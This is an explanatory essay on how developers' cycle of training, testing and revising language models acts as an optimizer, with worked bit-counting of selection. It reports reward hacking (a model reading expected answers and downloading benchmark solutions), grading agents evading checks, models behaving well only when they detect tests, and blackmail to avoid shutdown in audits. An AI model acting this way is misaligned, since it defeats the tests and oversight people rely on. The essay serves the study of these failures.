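# Developer Iteration and Model Selection as an Optimization Process

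## How a model is trained, tested and chosen

A large language model is a program that produces text one piece at a time. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers usually train many versions, test them, change the training process when the tests reveal a fault, and release a version that does well enough. One argument in AI safety is that this cycle is itself an optimizer and can favor models that pass the tests in ways nobody intended. The strength of this argument depends on where people make choices as they build a model and what options they choose between.

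### From raw text to a released model

Few companies describe those choices in detail. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence described them in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on six open models, the largest of which has about 375 billion weights.

Work on that model began with pretraining. Starting from random weights, the model learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and other material. This stage used most of the computing power, so the team made its main decisions beforehand by experimenting on much smaller models. To choose the data mixture, it compared one heavy in web text, one heavy in mathematics, and one heavy in the instruction-and-answer examples that developers normally save for later. For each mixture, the team trained 33 small models and extrapolated from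 their results to predict a larger model's average score on 13 benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). In trial runs at 1.5 billion weights, the instruction-heavy mixture scored 40.5 points and the web-heavy one 36.6. The extrapolation predicted that the web-heavy mixture would do better at larger sizes, and the team followed that prediction, although it extended to about twenty times the scale of the largest model it was based on.

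The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, also came from small models. In one round of trials, the team ran six small set-ups at nine learning rates each and kept the best. A group of runs that differ only in their settings is called a hyperparameter sweep. Hyperparameters are the settings people choose before training starts, unlike the weights, which training changes. *Want to understand hyperparameter selection (and why should theorists care)?* notes that developers without a clever method often use 10 to 100 times as much effort and computing to choose the settings as to train the final model. That is not feasible when the final run uses 15 trillion tokens, so the team tested settings on small models.

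Even a single pretraining run involves choosing between versions. The *K2-Horizon* software saved a checkpoint, a copy of the weights, about every 250 steps. When the error on the training text suddenly jumped, training restarted from a checkpoint. In the first phase of the largest model's pretraining, 184 of 267 such jumps happened on branches that the team later discarded. A monitoring program triggered restarts based on training error alone, and engineers stepped in when the same jump kept coming back. This kind of selection favors smooth training and has little direct bearing on how the finished model treats a user.

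The model trained on another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text before post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant or an agent. Supervised fine-tuning gives the model examples of good answers and trains it to reproduce them. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a reward function scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, calls reinforcement learning "a sculptor, not a source", because it cannot reinforce an attempt that the model never makes. Developers usually fine-tune first, but for its largest model the K2 Team started by training five specialist versions with reinforcement learning, then merged their weights into one model and fine-tuned it.

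People write the reward function, and small differences in its values can affect how the model behaves. For factual questions that had an answer, the *K2-Horizon* reward was 1 for a correct reply, 0 for a wrong one and 0.25 for "I don't know". Guessing therefore has a higher expected reward than saying "I don't know" whenever the chance of being right is above one in four. A developer who wanted a more cautious model could raise the 0.25. Developers also fix the tasks and their scoring during training. *Avalon-M1* (2026) records 305 fixes across 114 repositories of training environments over one run. Some of those environments had leaked the answers to their tasks.

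Developers also choose among finished runs. Every run has a seed, the number that fixes its random choices, such as the order of the data. Fine-tuning scores in *Tulu 3* (2024) varied noticeably with the seed, and the developers kept the best single run. Scores also vary from one checkpoint to the next within a run, as the benchmark curves in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) show, so a checkpoint can look better than it is by chance. The procedure in *Olmo 3* (2025) was more elaborate. Its developers fine-tuned their 32-billion-weight reasoning model at four learning rates, shortlisted checkpoints by their scores on a suite of benchmarks, and then asked each one a set of "vibe-test" questions to see how it came across. They kept a blend of two checkpoints trained at different learning rates. Training took 36 hours, and evaluating, blending and confirming took about 12 more.

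When a model fails a test, developers revise how they train it. In one large set of practice coding tasks, the K2 Team had put every project in a folder called "/workspace". When later tests put the project somewhere else, the model still looked for that folder, and its pass rate fell by 40% on tasks that did not state the location. The team then varied the folder names in the training data. Two of the smaller *K2-Horizon* models tended to get stuck repeating themselves, so the team added a short extra training stage for them.

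The release decision comes last. The K2 Team ran and published safety evaluations of its models. A developer who dislikes the results can hold the model back, or change something and repeat the process.

### The inner loop and the outer loop

This history involves two processes, which a small experiment makes easy to tell apart. In *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), researchers trained language models to play ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, using fifteen different recipes for the training data. They tested sixteen checkpoints from each run on a set of trial games, then selected the checkpoint from each run that won the largest share.

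The inner loop, gradient descent, produced the lines. At each step, the training software calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error on the current examples, then makes that change. The outer loop produced the circles by comparing 240 trained candidate models and keeping fifteen, without changing any weights. Picking one checkpoint out of sixteen is equivalent to halving the number of options four times, so it provides at most four bits of selection.

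In this experiment, the outer loop ran once. If the researchers had studied the circles, used them to write a sixteenth recipe and trained again, they would have been doing what developers of large models routinely do. In *K2-Horizon*, for example, the developers evaluated the model throughout development and used the findings to inform later data and training stages.

### Training, validation and test data

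The ALFWorld researchers needed three separate sets of games. They used 32 games as training data, the examples a model learns from through gradient descent. Another 96 were validation data (they call this a "dev set"), which people use to choose between candidates. The remaining 134 were test data, and the researchers ran only the circled checkpoints on them.

The validation games cannot also serve as the test, because choosing the highest of sixteen scores tends to select for good luck as well as good play. Each checkpoint played 768 rounds, which reduces the luck but does not remove it. A new set of games avoids this bias because its scores were not used to pick the winner. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) likewise used 4,500 mathematics problems to choose learning rates and a separate set of 500, called MATH-500, for its reported results.

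This is harder to keep up in large projects. The K2 Team searched its training data for benchmark questions and removed more than 88,000 documents that contained them. That keeps the questions out of the inner loop, but the scores can still influence the outer loop. Five of the eight benchmarks on which *K2-Horizon* reports its models before post-training were among the 13 that had guided the choice of data mixture.

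The last round of fine-tuning raises the same difficulty. After reinforcement learning and merging, the largest model passed 46.1% of attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Evaluation had revealed several weaknesses, including trouble with unfamiliar formats for running agents. The team fine-tuned on data that included transcripts from the same software the benchmark runs on, and the released model passed 70.2%. Replies that this software could not read fell from 3.26 per attempt to 0.11. Some of the gain surely comes from better work at a terminal and some from familiarity with the benchmark's format, but the score alone does not separate the two. A benchmark used to guide training in this way serves as validation data, even if it is not labeled as such.

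### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A developer may want a model that writes sound code, and can measure whether the code passes a set of tests. The test result is a proxy, a measured score that stands in for the soundness of the code. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once people optimize for the measure.

The law can easily apply in reinforcement learning. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains that a reward only partly specifies the objective, so training reinforces behavior that satisfies the reward but defeats its purpose, just as it would a real solution. Researchers call such behavior reward hacking.

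To check how often this happened on Terminal-Bench, the K2 Team had another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read all 500 of the released model's passing attempts. It flagged 24. In several of these, the released model had read expected answers that were visible in the task's files, and in four it had downloaded the benchmark's own solutions from the internet. Counting the flagged attempts as failures lowers the *K2-Horizon* score from 70.2% to 66.9%. So the proxy was mostly sound here, and its errors were concentrated in 10 of the 89 tasks.

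Developers can make a proxy stricter when they find a loophole in it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using a second model to inspect code that passed the tests, and giving zero reward when that model found a hack. The stricter reward is still a proxy, since the second model can be wrong too.

### Edge instantiation and the nearest unblocked strategy

Two older ideas describe what optimizing a proxy might do in extreme cases. Both come from entries that the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote for Arbital, a reference wiki.

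Edge instantiation means satisfying a stated criterion through an extreme or unnatural case that its author did not intend. Arbital's *Edge instantiation* illustrates it with an early proposal by the researcher Bill Hibbard to give an AI the goal of making people smile and train it to recognize smiles from pictures. Yudkowsky replied that such an AI would fill the universe with microscopic smiley faces. If the goal counts smiles and ignores their size, the AI gets the highest count by making them as small as possible. On this account, the problem is more than ambiguity, because an ambiguous instruction might still produce an ordinary result by chance, while a maximizer pushes whatever the criterion leaves out to an extreme.

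A nearest unblocked strategy is the closest alternative an AI finds after someone forbids a bad solution. In an example from Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, programmers give an AI the goal of human happiness, and it begins planning to give people heroin. They add a penalty for heroin, and it switches to cocaine. They penalize every drug they can list, and it starts looking into a new one. Each penalty rules out particular options but leaves the goal that made them attractive, so the AI's next plan is the closest one that is not penalized.

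The entry sets two conditions for this. The domain must be too rich for anyone to list all the neighboring options, which rules out tic-tac-toe. The AI must also either choose actions for their consequences or be "conducting some other search" that can stumble on a similar solution when the first is blocked.

The dispute is over the second condition. Yudkowsky framed both ideas around an agent that looks over possible plans and takes the best. In the comments on Arbital, a reader named Paul took the examples as an argument against one kind of design, an AI with an explicit goal and a list of exceptions, which he thought sensible developers would not pursue anyway. The entry's author replied that the real disagreement might be over whether advanced agents will "take the maximum of anything over a rich space".

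A language model is not much like a plan-maximizer. It has no written goal to patch. Gradient descent changes its weights a little at a time. If reinforcement learning can only strengthen attempts the model already makes, a bizarre solution with a perfect score has no effect on training until the model happens to try it. This is a good reason to doubt that training will jump straight to the equivalent of microscopic smiley faces.

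The K2 Team encountered a pattern of patch and evasion when it built practice tasks for *K2-Horizon*. The team used an agent running on an existing language model to write each task's environment and the script that graded solutions. In early runs, the agent often wrote scripts that did not run real tests. The team added automatic checks for the telltale patterns, but agents got around the checks with scripts of a different form. The team then added another language model to read each script and its results. Nobody had given the agent an explicit goal with penalty terms. That is a reason to doubt the pattern, but a weaker one because the agent got rejected work back to try again, and repeated trying is a modest kind of search.

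So the search need not take place inside a single act of planning. Yudkowsky argues on Arbital that one strongly optimizing stage anywhere in an agent's thinking is enough to produce an extreme result, even if every other stage would have accepted an ordinary one. He meant stages of the agent's own reasoning, but developers who train candidates, drop the ones that fail and revise the training recipe are also searching, over models instead of plans. If a trained network does not itself search for the plan that scores best, does the developers' search make up for that?

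## The argument that revising until tests pass selects for edge cases

People who think the developers' search makes up for it often leave some steps of their argument unstated. The full argument has five premises.

1. Candidates differ in their dispositions. A disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way across situations, including ones nobody has tested.
2. Tests track the wanted disposition imperfectly, so a candidate can pass without having it.
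3. Developers revise until the tests pass. When a candidate fails, they change the recipe and train another.
4. This applies enough selection to reach rare candidates, which a developer who trained a single model would almost never get.
5. Some of the rare candidates that pass are edge cases. They satisfy the tests in a way nobody intended, and they behave badly elsewhere.

The conclusion is that the outer loop can produce a model that passes every test but behaves badly in use, even though nobody wanted such a model and the model never searched for a way around the tests.

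The premises show that revising until tests pass can produce a bad model that passes, but not that it probably will, because they don't establish how many good candidates also pass. If 99 out of 100 passing candidates are fine, the released model is probably fine too.

In an example from Arbital's *Context disaster*, a stranger promises to hand over a billion dollars on Wednesday, in a deal that would let a con man steal ten billion. On Tuesday the nervous recipient tests the stranger by asking for some five-dollar bills. An altruist and a con man would both hand them over, so the likelihood ratio is about 1:1 and the test is useless. It also does no harm, because if one stranger in ten was a con man before the test, about one in ten of those who pass is a con man. Testing increases the share of bad candidates only if they pass more often than good ones. That could happen if a model that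 games the tests makes fewer visible mistakes than an honest model.

### Patching a goal round after round

The argument descends from Yudkowsky's story about the AI that wants to make people happy. After the AI starts looking into a new drug, the story continues for several more rounds. The programmers find a category that covers the AI forcing any psychoactive drug on anyone, so the AI plans a separate machine to administer the heroin. They penalize machines, and it plans to pay humans instead. They penalize all involuntary drugging, and it plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin willingly. They penalize persuasion, and the AI goes back to helping landladies take out the garbage. The problem seems solved. Once the AI is too capable for anyone to edit against its will, however, it notices that it could alter people's brains to produce extreme levels of natural opiates.

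Arbital also states the pattern in symbols. In round *i*, the AI has a goal *U_i*, and people dislike *X_i*, the best outcome it can reach under that goal. The programmers add a penalty *P_i*, which gives a new goal *U_(i+1)*. The penalty seems to work when the programmers check it, because the AI can consider few options at that stage. Once the AI can consider more, it settles on *X_(i+1)*, which resembles *X_i* but differs just enough to escape the penalty.

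This story illustrates imperfect tests, repeated revision and a bad result that passes, but a single AI does all the searching. The heroin plan keeps reappearing because the AI is looking for something like it. In the outer-loop version, the bad result has to come from the variety among candidates and the amount of selection (the first and fourth premises) instead of from an AI's planning.

Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko is an old example of a search over designs finding edge cases. It designed fleets for a naval wargame tournament whose rules required each fleet to hold some ships back as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships for this, so that damaged ships at the front could trade places with fresh ones at the rear. The rules allowed the maneuver, but players had tried it only in desperation. The organizers changed the rule for 1982. According to Lenat, the changes opened more loopholes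 than they closed, including one in which a damaged ship sank itself to keep the fleet agile. The search found these loopholes even though the ships had no goals of their own. However, testing a fleet on paper costs far less than training a language model.

### Fixing a problem or hiding it

A second argument starts with how revision affects the developers' own view of their product. Suppose a software executive pays programmers a bonus for reducing the number of error messages on her dashboard. Some fix bugs and others make the program fail silently, but the number falls either way. Rewarding whoever lowers the number is enough to produce this result, even if nobody is dishonest.

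Some alignment researchers see the same structure in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training favors the kinds they rate highly. If raters systematically miss a certain kind of mistake, training does not penalize it and may encourage it. Engineering by iteration depends on seeing what goes wrong, so on this view, repeatedly training away visible faults can leave a model with only the faults its developers have missed.

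These researchers add that tests miss some problems because nobody thinks to look for them, or because the harm takes too long to appear. Leaded gasoline made engines run more smoothly, and a laboratory trial would not have revealed the harm that decades of use did to people. They conclude that safety research should concentrate on the cases where iteration fails, because where it works, customers complain and companies fix the fault anyway.

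Critics answer that this treats iteration as either working or failing. They say RLHF removes some problems and hides others, and if the underlying problem is only moderately hard, the balance could be good enough and extra research on the method could make the difference. Defenders reply that such cases are rare, because ordinary commercial pressure already supplies so much iteration that a little more will seldom change the outcome. Neither side has measured how the cases are distributed. Another commenter focused on time, arguing that trial and error may well find a solution eventually, but developers have only a limited number of tries before a failure they cannot undo.

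The dashboard example shows that a score can improve while the product does not, but not that hiding problems is more common than fixing them. That depends on which is easier. A programmer can often silence an error message with one line of code, so hiding an error has an obvious advantage over fixing it. For a language model, nobody knows in general whether hiding or fixing is easier to learn.

*Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) suggests one reason hiding could be easy. In the car industry, a defeat device is software that reduces an engine's emissions when it detects a test. Internet text often discusses evaluations, audits and deception, so a model trained to predict it also learns something about what an evaluation looks like. Rewarding good behavior during tests could then reinforce behaving well when the situation resembles a test. The paper also extends the third premise beyond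 any one company. Developers everywhere build their next models to score higher on the same published benchmarks, a pressure it calls "functionally identical to RLHF". That overstates the similarity, because RLHF adjusts a model's weights directly, while a public ranking only affects which models and recipes people keep.

### What a model learns from a patch

Yudkowsky's story also assumes that the AI takes each patch literally. A system that learns from examples might infer the general rule instead. In a standard illustration, a cleaning robot knocks over a white vase, and its owners forbid it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one, so they forbid it to break blue vases, and then red ones. If the robot treated these bans as evidence about what its owners want, it could infer that it should not break any vases.

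Developers of language models already write patches with this in mind. When a *K2-Horizon* model kept looking for projects in "/workspace", the team varied the folder names across its training tasks instead of just adding one more folder to the data. This variation encourages the model to check where the project is.

Several lessons can fit the same patches. If the reward comes from a person pressing a button, "get the button pressed" explains the rewards just as well as "do what the person wants", and it may be simpler. It is also a big leap from inferring that a robot should spare all vases to inferring, from similar everyday examples, that it should not imprison small children. The Arbital entry is pessimistic about this leap because "low-value" sounds like one simple idea but summarizes an enormous number of human preferences, and a set of labeled examples is unlikely to cover them all.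 The entry predates today's language models, which can explain why heroin is not what anyone means by happiness. That removes part of the difficulty, but a model could still understand the point of a patch and not be disposed to act on it.

Nate Soares (2023) argues in *Deep Deceptiveness* that some tendencies would survive even careful patching. Developers might train an AI against every hint of deception, but if deceiving them would still serve its objectives, an AI that is good at solving problems in general will tend to make use of that fact. It could come to deceive them by combining skills that each look innocent on their own. The argument assumes that the AI has objectives that deception would serve, which is much of what the fifth premise is meant to establish.

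### Three conclusions that often run together

People who say that developers "select for passing the tests" may mean that the score overstates how good the chosen model is, that the model is disposed to pass tests rather than to do what the tests are meant to check, or that the model is an extreme solution, the kind of edge case the five premises describe. Evidence for one of these claims is often presented as evidence for another.

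A company that wants a model to fix bugs might train 20 candidates, give each the same 200 bugs, and release the one that fixes the most.

Suppose first that all 20 candidate models are equally good, and that each has a 70% chance of fixing any given bug. Through luck alone, the top scorer will typically fix about 76% of them. On new bugs, it will fix about 70%. The score overstates the model's quality, but the model writes ordinary code that isn't aimed at passing tests. This result doesn't depend on the first premise, because the candidates have identical dispositions.

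Now suppose that the chosen model is disposed only to make the supplied tests pass. The company's tests and its customers' tests are equally thorough, so a fix that passes is a real fix. The model scores 70% and goes on to fix 70% of customers' bugs with normal code, so the score is accurate. This disposition makes a difference only when someone gives the model a faulty test. It will then break working code to pass the test, whereas a better model would point out the mistake.

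In a third version, the chosen model fixes every bug, however small, by rewriting the entire program. The score accurately reflects how often these rewrites work, and the model also rewrites programs when there are no tests, so it isn't doing this to pass them. The bugs get fixed, as the company asked, but by a method so extreme that the company never thought to rule it out.

The flagged Terminal-Bench attempts, which raised the *K2-Horizon* score by about three points, are evidence for the first conclusion. Reading the expected answers from a task's files is also some evidence for the second, at least in those tasks, but it is very weak evidence about the third. To reach the third conclusion, the five premises need an additional one, that the extreme solution is harmful outside the tests. A company maintaining the rewritten programs might not discover that harm until late.

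### The case for iteration

Almost every safe technology became safe because people built it badly, watched it fail and built it again. The philosopher John Danaher drew on this in what he called the safety test objection to stories of AI catastrophe. The objection is that developers can test an AI in a constrained environment before they release it, and that rigorous testing should ensure it is friendly.

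Arbital compares the problem to drawing balls from barrels. Random draws from one barrel support statistical conclusions about the next ball from that barrel, but not about a ball from a different barrel. An AI with few options under supervision and a more capable AI with many options may be like different barrels. This is a sound reply to the claim that testing the first can "ensure" how the second behaves. It is a weaker reply to the claim that testing merely helps, because two barrels can be alike, and engineers routinely use tests in one situation to learn about another.

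In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano (2022) accepts that humanity has to get alignment right on the first try that really matters, but he thinks researchers can still learn from earlier failures, because they can study small-scale versions of the problem and see which methods work. He concedes that AI companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so failures may not force them to solve it in time.

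Christiano also offers an analogy that bears on the fifth premise. He compares the outer loop to selective breeding, in which breeders choose which animals to continue with based on their behavior. He thinks that if someone bred humans for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, they would quite likely have those traits across the range of current human behavior. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the program carefully, he would expect it to break down only at a level far beyond present human abilities. On this view, repeatedly testing and selecting for friendliness mostly produces real friendliness. However, breeders start with animals whose minds they partly understand, and it is unclear how much that helps them.

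The most direct evidence for iteration comes from *Alignment is not solved* (2026) by Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic. Leike describes how the company measures misbehavior with an auditing agent, a language model that tries to get another model to misbehave in a difficult scenario, such as an imminent shutdown that the model can prevent only by letting people come to harm. A separate model judges the result. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, behaved far better than the models of that May, and Claude Opus 4.5 did better again in November. The fixes were simple. For one family of problems, which included blackmailing people to avoid being shut down, Anthropic added some example answers, some reinforcement learning tasks and some artificial data for the model that assigns rewards. The measured rate of these problems fell to about zero with Sonnet 4.5 and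 was still about zero when Leike wrote in January 2026.

Anthropic used the audits to guide its fixes, so they are validation data by the standard of the previous section, and some of the improvement on them is to be expected. But while developing Opus 4.5, the company found and removed a dataset that was making the model much better at recognizing evaluations. If good behavior had depended on recognizing evaluations, the model should have behaved worse afterward. Instead, the finished model was both less aware of being evaluated and less misaligned. Other things also changed during development, but the result is still evidence against the defeat-device explanation for that model. Leike does not expect the method to work indefinitely. He writes that once people can no longer understand what a model is doing, developers will in effect be raising the score on a test that they cannot inspect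 and only partly believe.

Jeremy Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, thinks that iteration will run out of useful feedback before then. He asks readers to imagine building a new kind of cargo ship with only a lake to test it on. Trips across the lake will soon help the builders fix leaks and drag, but won't show whether the ship can survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Careful builders can still succeed by estimating the force of the waves and testing the strength of each part separately. Gillen argues that AI developers have no comparable theory of how training shapes behavior in very different situations. When they add examples of a fault to the training data, the fault goes away, but they can't tell whether they have removed its cause from the model or "just taught it to pass the tests".

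Gillen considers this path nearly certain to fail. He reached this view by working through hypothetical designs and listing flaws that testing would miss but later conditions would expose. He acknowledges that someone looking for such flaws may collect many implausible ones. One reader asked whether the argument presupposes that the model has no underlying willingness to accept correction. Gillen replied that his claim is about underspecification. He thinks the model probably starts with flaws, and the tests leave too much undecided to remove whole classes of them.

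The selection argument differs from the one in the five premises. If most candidates have a hidden flaw from the start, a developer who trains one model and never revises it will probably release a flawed model, and iteration merely fails to prevent this. In the selection argument, iteration is part of the cause, because it finds bad candidates that would otherwise be too rare to turn up. Arbital gives a reason to doubt that filtering can find very rare candidates. Someone who generates random programs and keeps those that sort a list correctly will normally end up with none, because working programs are too rare to appear in any reasonable number of tries. A harmful edge case that is equally rare would be just as unlikely to turn up. How rare a candidate developers can find depends on how many they compare.

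## Counting selection in bits

Picking one candidate out of a thousand takes about ten bits of selection, and picking one out of a million takes about twenty. Training a thousand times as many models therefore only doubles the selection, at least when the developer plans them all in advance. The number of bits can grow much faster when early results shape later candidates.

### Optimization power

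Yudkowsky proposed a general measure of this kind in a 2008 essay, *Measuring Optimization Power*. It requires ranking the possible outcomes and choosing a baseline, which gives the probability of each outcome when nobody is optimizing. If *p* is the chance that a draw from the baseline does at least as well as the actual outcome, the optimization power is −log2 *p*. Reaching the second best of eight equally likely outcomes takes two bits, because a random draw does at least that well a quarter of the time, and a one-in-a-million result takes 19.9 bits.

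For the outer loop, one reasonable baseline is a single untested training run. The developers pick a learning rate, a data mixture and a seed at random from the values they were willing to try, and release the resulting model. If one in 500 such models would score as well as the one they actually released, the released model reflects about nine bits of optimization power.

A model picked at random, without any testing, still has an average optimization power of 1.4 bits, because some picks rank near the top by luck. The measure is therefore more useful for describing a process that developers repeat than for grading a single result.

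Critics have mostly objected to the choice of baseline. In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a reader pointed out that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, so the same taco could represent almost no optimization or a great deal. The reader thought that choosing the default distribution was basically the whole problem. The choice matters a lot for a language model. If the baseline is a network with random weights, any model that writes English is extremely improbable, and gradient descent deserves nearly all the credit. If the baseline is other models made with similar recipes, the released model may be improbable by only a few bits, which are the outer loop's contribution.

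Other readers objected that the measure ignores effort. A random guess can be equally likely to solve a subtraction problem and a hard logic puzzle, so solving either one counts for the same number of bits. This matters less for the outer loop, where the number of training runs reflects effort fairly directly.

A third complaint, from *How to measure optimisation power*, is that the measure ignores how much better the result is. A solution could be ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one and only slightly better. Defenders replied that this is a fact about the problem. If half of all solutions are worth at least 0.99 out of a possible 1, one bit of selection is enough to reach 0.99, and the next hundred bits can add at most 0.01. That seems right, but it means that a count of bits needs a second number to show how much the result improved. Attempts to combine the two have had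 little success. *Optimisation Measures* lists six natural requirements for a measure that uses the size of improvements as well as their order, and proves that only a rescaled version of expected utility, the average value of the outcome, meets all six.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers, shortly before it released Llama 4. Picking one of 27 takes at most 4.8 bits. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) estimates that a developer who reports only the best of 27 would gain about 45 rating points from the randomness of human votes alone, in a sample where the typical model had 163 matches. With many more votes per model, that gain would shrink toward zero, even though the selection would still take up to 4.8 bits.

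### The ceiling on choosing one of N

Suppose one training run has probability *p* of producing a model with some property, such as a hidden flaw. If a developer trains N candidates and keeps one, the kept model can have the flaw only if at least one candidate has it, and the probability of that is at most N times *p*. Selection can therefore make any property at most N times more likely, which is why the ceiling is log2 N bits. With 800 candidates, a one-in-a-million flaw has at most a 1 in 1,250 chance of being in the released model.

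This argument holds for any method of choosing, even if the candidates are not independent. The developer would come near the ceiling only by picking the flawed candidate almost every time there was one.

For an average figure, statisticians use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It takes the ratio by which selection made each model likelier, and averages the logarithm of that ratio over the models that selection produces. For the best of N independent draws, the calculation is easiest with percentiles. Let *u* be a model's percentile among single draws, from 0 to 1. The best of N falls below *u* only if all N do, which has probability *u*^N, so selection multiplies the density at *u* by N*u*^(N−1). At the very top this ratio is N, which matches the ceiling, and lower down it is smaller. The average of ln *u* over selected models is −1/N, so the average logarithm of the ratio is

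ln N − (N−1)/N.

The result is in nats, each equal to about 1.44 bits. For large N, it is about one nat below the ceiling of ln N. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives bounds for a family of divergences. The bounds rise from this average toward ln N as the divergence puts more weight on the largest ratios.

| Candidates | Ceiling (bits) | Divergence, best of N (bits) |
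|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 16 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| 27 | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| 80 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| 800 | 9.6 | 8.2 |
| 60,000 | 15.9 | 14.4 |

The bottom row comes from OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, which uses it to illustrate that choosing the best of N suits only small amounts of optimization.

The formula is exact when scores never tie, but in general it is only an upper bound. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed this after researchers who sample many answers from a language model and keep the best one had often treated the formula as exact. The paper's counterexample has two equally likely outcomes, one better than the other. After a few draws the better one has almost certainly appeared, so further draws change little. The true divergence never exceeds one bit, even though the formula's value grows without limit as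 N increases. The paper also proved that the formula is nearly exact when the same outcome is unlikely to come up twice among the N draws.

Two training runs often tie on a coarse test, even though their weights are almost never identical, and these ties lower the divergence just as identical weights would. If half of all candidates pass a release test, a developer who picks any passing model has done one bit of selection, even with 800 candidates. More generally, keeping the first candidate that passes is −log2(pass rate) bits of selection, as OpenAI notes for samples of any kind. This is the same as Yudkowsky's measure, with passing the test as the outcome to match.

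### One sweep, worked through

Suppose a developer tries 5 learning rates, 4 data mixtures and 4 seeds in every combination, and saves 10 checkpoints from each run. That makes 800 candidates, so picking one takes at most 9.6 bits. The learning rate accounts for 2.3 of these, the mixture for 2, the seed for 2 and the checkpoint for 3.3. The divergence formula gives 8.2 bits, but this is approximate because a grid of fixed settings is not a set of independent draws.

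The 800 candidates come from only 80 training runs. Ten checkpoints from the same run share most of their training, so they tend to pass or fail together, and the 800 candidates behave like a smaller number of independent ones. Physicists have the same problem when they search a large set of data for signs of a new particle. *On hypothesis testing, trials factor, hypertests and the BumpHunter* (2011) defines an effective number of trials. N tests count as one trial if they always agree, as N if they are independent, and as something in between if they are partly correlated.

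A formula from genetics, which *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) attributes to Nyholt, gives a rough estimate of the effective number of results. When M results all correlate with one another at the same level *r*, that number is 1 + (M − 1)(1 − *r*²). If the ten checkpoints of each run correlate at 0.9, they count as about 2.7. The sweep then has about 217 effective candidates, and the ceiling drops from 9.6 bits to 7.8. If the checkpoints in each run were perfect copies, the ceiling would drop to 6.3 bits. Because bits are logarithmic, discarding nine-tenths of the candidates lowers the ceiling by only about a third.

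Late checkpoints from the same training run still differ in their scores. *Signal and Noise* (2025) compared several sources of random variation and found that benchmarks whose scores varied a lot between runs with different starting weights also tended to vary a lot among the last checkpoints of a single run (an R² of 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect relationship). A developer who cannot afford more training runs can therefore still find some lucky scores by saving more checkpoints.

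The correlation also depends on what the developer measures. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) examined related models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. For one family, the scores correlated at 0.46 when the researchers resampled individual questions and at 0.92 when they resampled whole subjects. By Nyholt's formula, 27 such models would count as about 21 in the first case and 5 in the second. A set of candidates therefore has no single effective number. Two checkpoints could have nearly the same coding score and still respond differently to a threat of shutdown, so it is safest to use the full ceiling for a disposition that nobody has measured.

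### What more trials buy

How much an extra bit improves the best score depends on how scores vary across settings. Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, measured this with random search, in which each trial picks its hyperparameters independently of earlier trials. They trained 1,024 models on each of three tasks: pretraining a small language model, fine-tuning a language model on a standard test of inference between sentences, and training an image classifier.

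If F(*y*) is the chance that one trial gets an error of *y* or lower, the chance that the best of *k* trials does so is 1 − (1 − F(*y*))^*k*. In experiments, F(*y*) grew roughly in proportion to (*y* − α)^(γ/2) near the lowest achievable error, α. The exponent depends on γ, the effective number of hyperparameters, which is smaller than the number the developer adjusts because some settings hardly matter near the optimum. It was about 1 for fine-tuning, where the search covered five hyperparameters, and about 2 for image classifiers, where it covered seven.

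Together, these formulas imply that the typical gap between the best trial and α shrinks in proportion to *k*^(−2/γ). Each doubling of the number of trials halves the gap when γ is 2 and cuts it to a quarter when γ is 1. Every extra bit requires twice as many additional runs as the last one and yields a smaller improvement.

Differences between random seeds eventually obscure differences between recipes. When Lourie and colleagues retrained the image classifier 128 times with the same settings, its error rates followed a bell curve, with a standard deviation of about 0.12 percentage points for good settings. Once the remaining gap is smaller than that, more trials mostly find luckier seeds. The developer is still adding bits of selection, but very few of them help find a better recipe.

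### Parallel trials and successive rounds

In random search and in the 800-candidate sweep, no result affects which models the developer trains. Suppose instead that a developer trains 80 models one after another, and each passes or fails a test. There are 2^80 possible sequences of results. If every result changes the next recipe, each sequence could lead to a different final model, which allows up to 80 bits of selection. Picking the best of 80 models planned in advance allows only 6.3 bits.

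A small example shows how this happens. Suppose a recipe consists of ten yes-or-no choices, such as whether to include a certain dataset, and each choice helps or hurts regardless of the others. There are 1,024 possible recipes. A developer who plans every run in advance needs all 1,024 to be sure of training the best one. A developer who changes one choice at a time, keeping the changes that help, needs eleven. (The developer could also test the ten changes side by side, but would then need another round to combine the ones that worked.)

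Selection grows by at most one bit per answer. If a model passes 99% of the time, a pass is expected, so each answer carries about 0.08 bits on average and eighty answers carry 6.5 bits. The total also depends on how the developer responds to the answers. If the only response to a failure is to train again with a new seed, the process is rejection sampling, and the total is −log2 of the pass rate no matter how many attempts it takes. Selection also grows more slowly when choices interact, because a change that helps now may hurt after the next revision.

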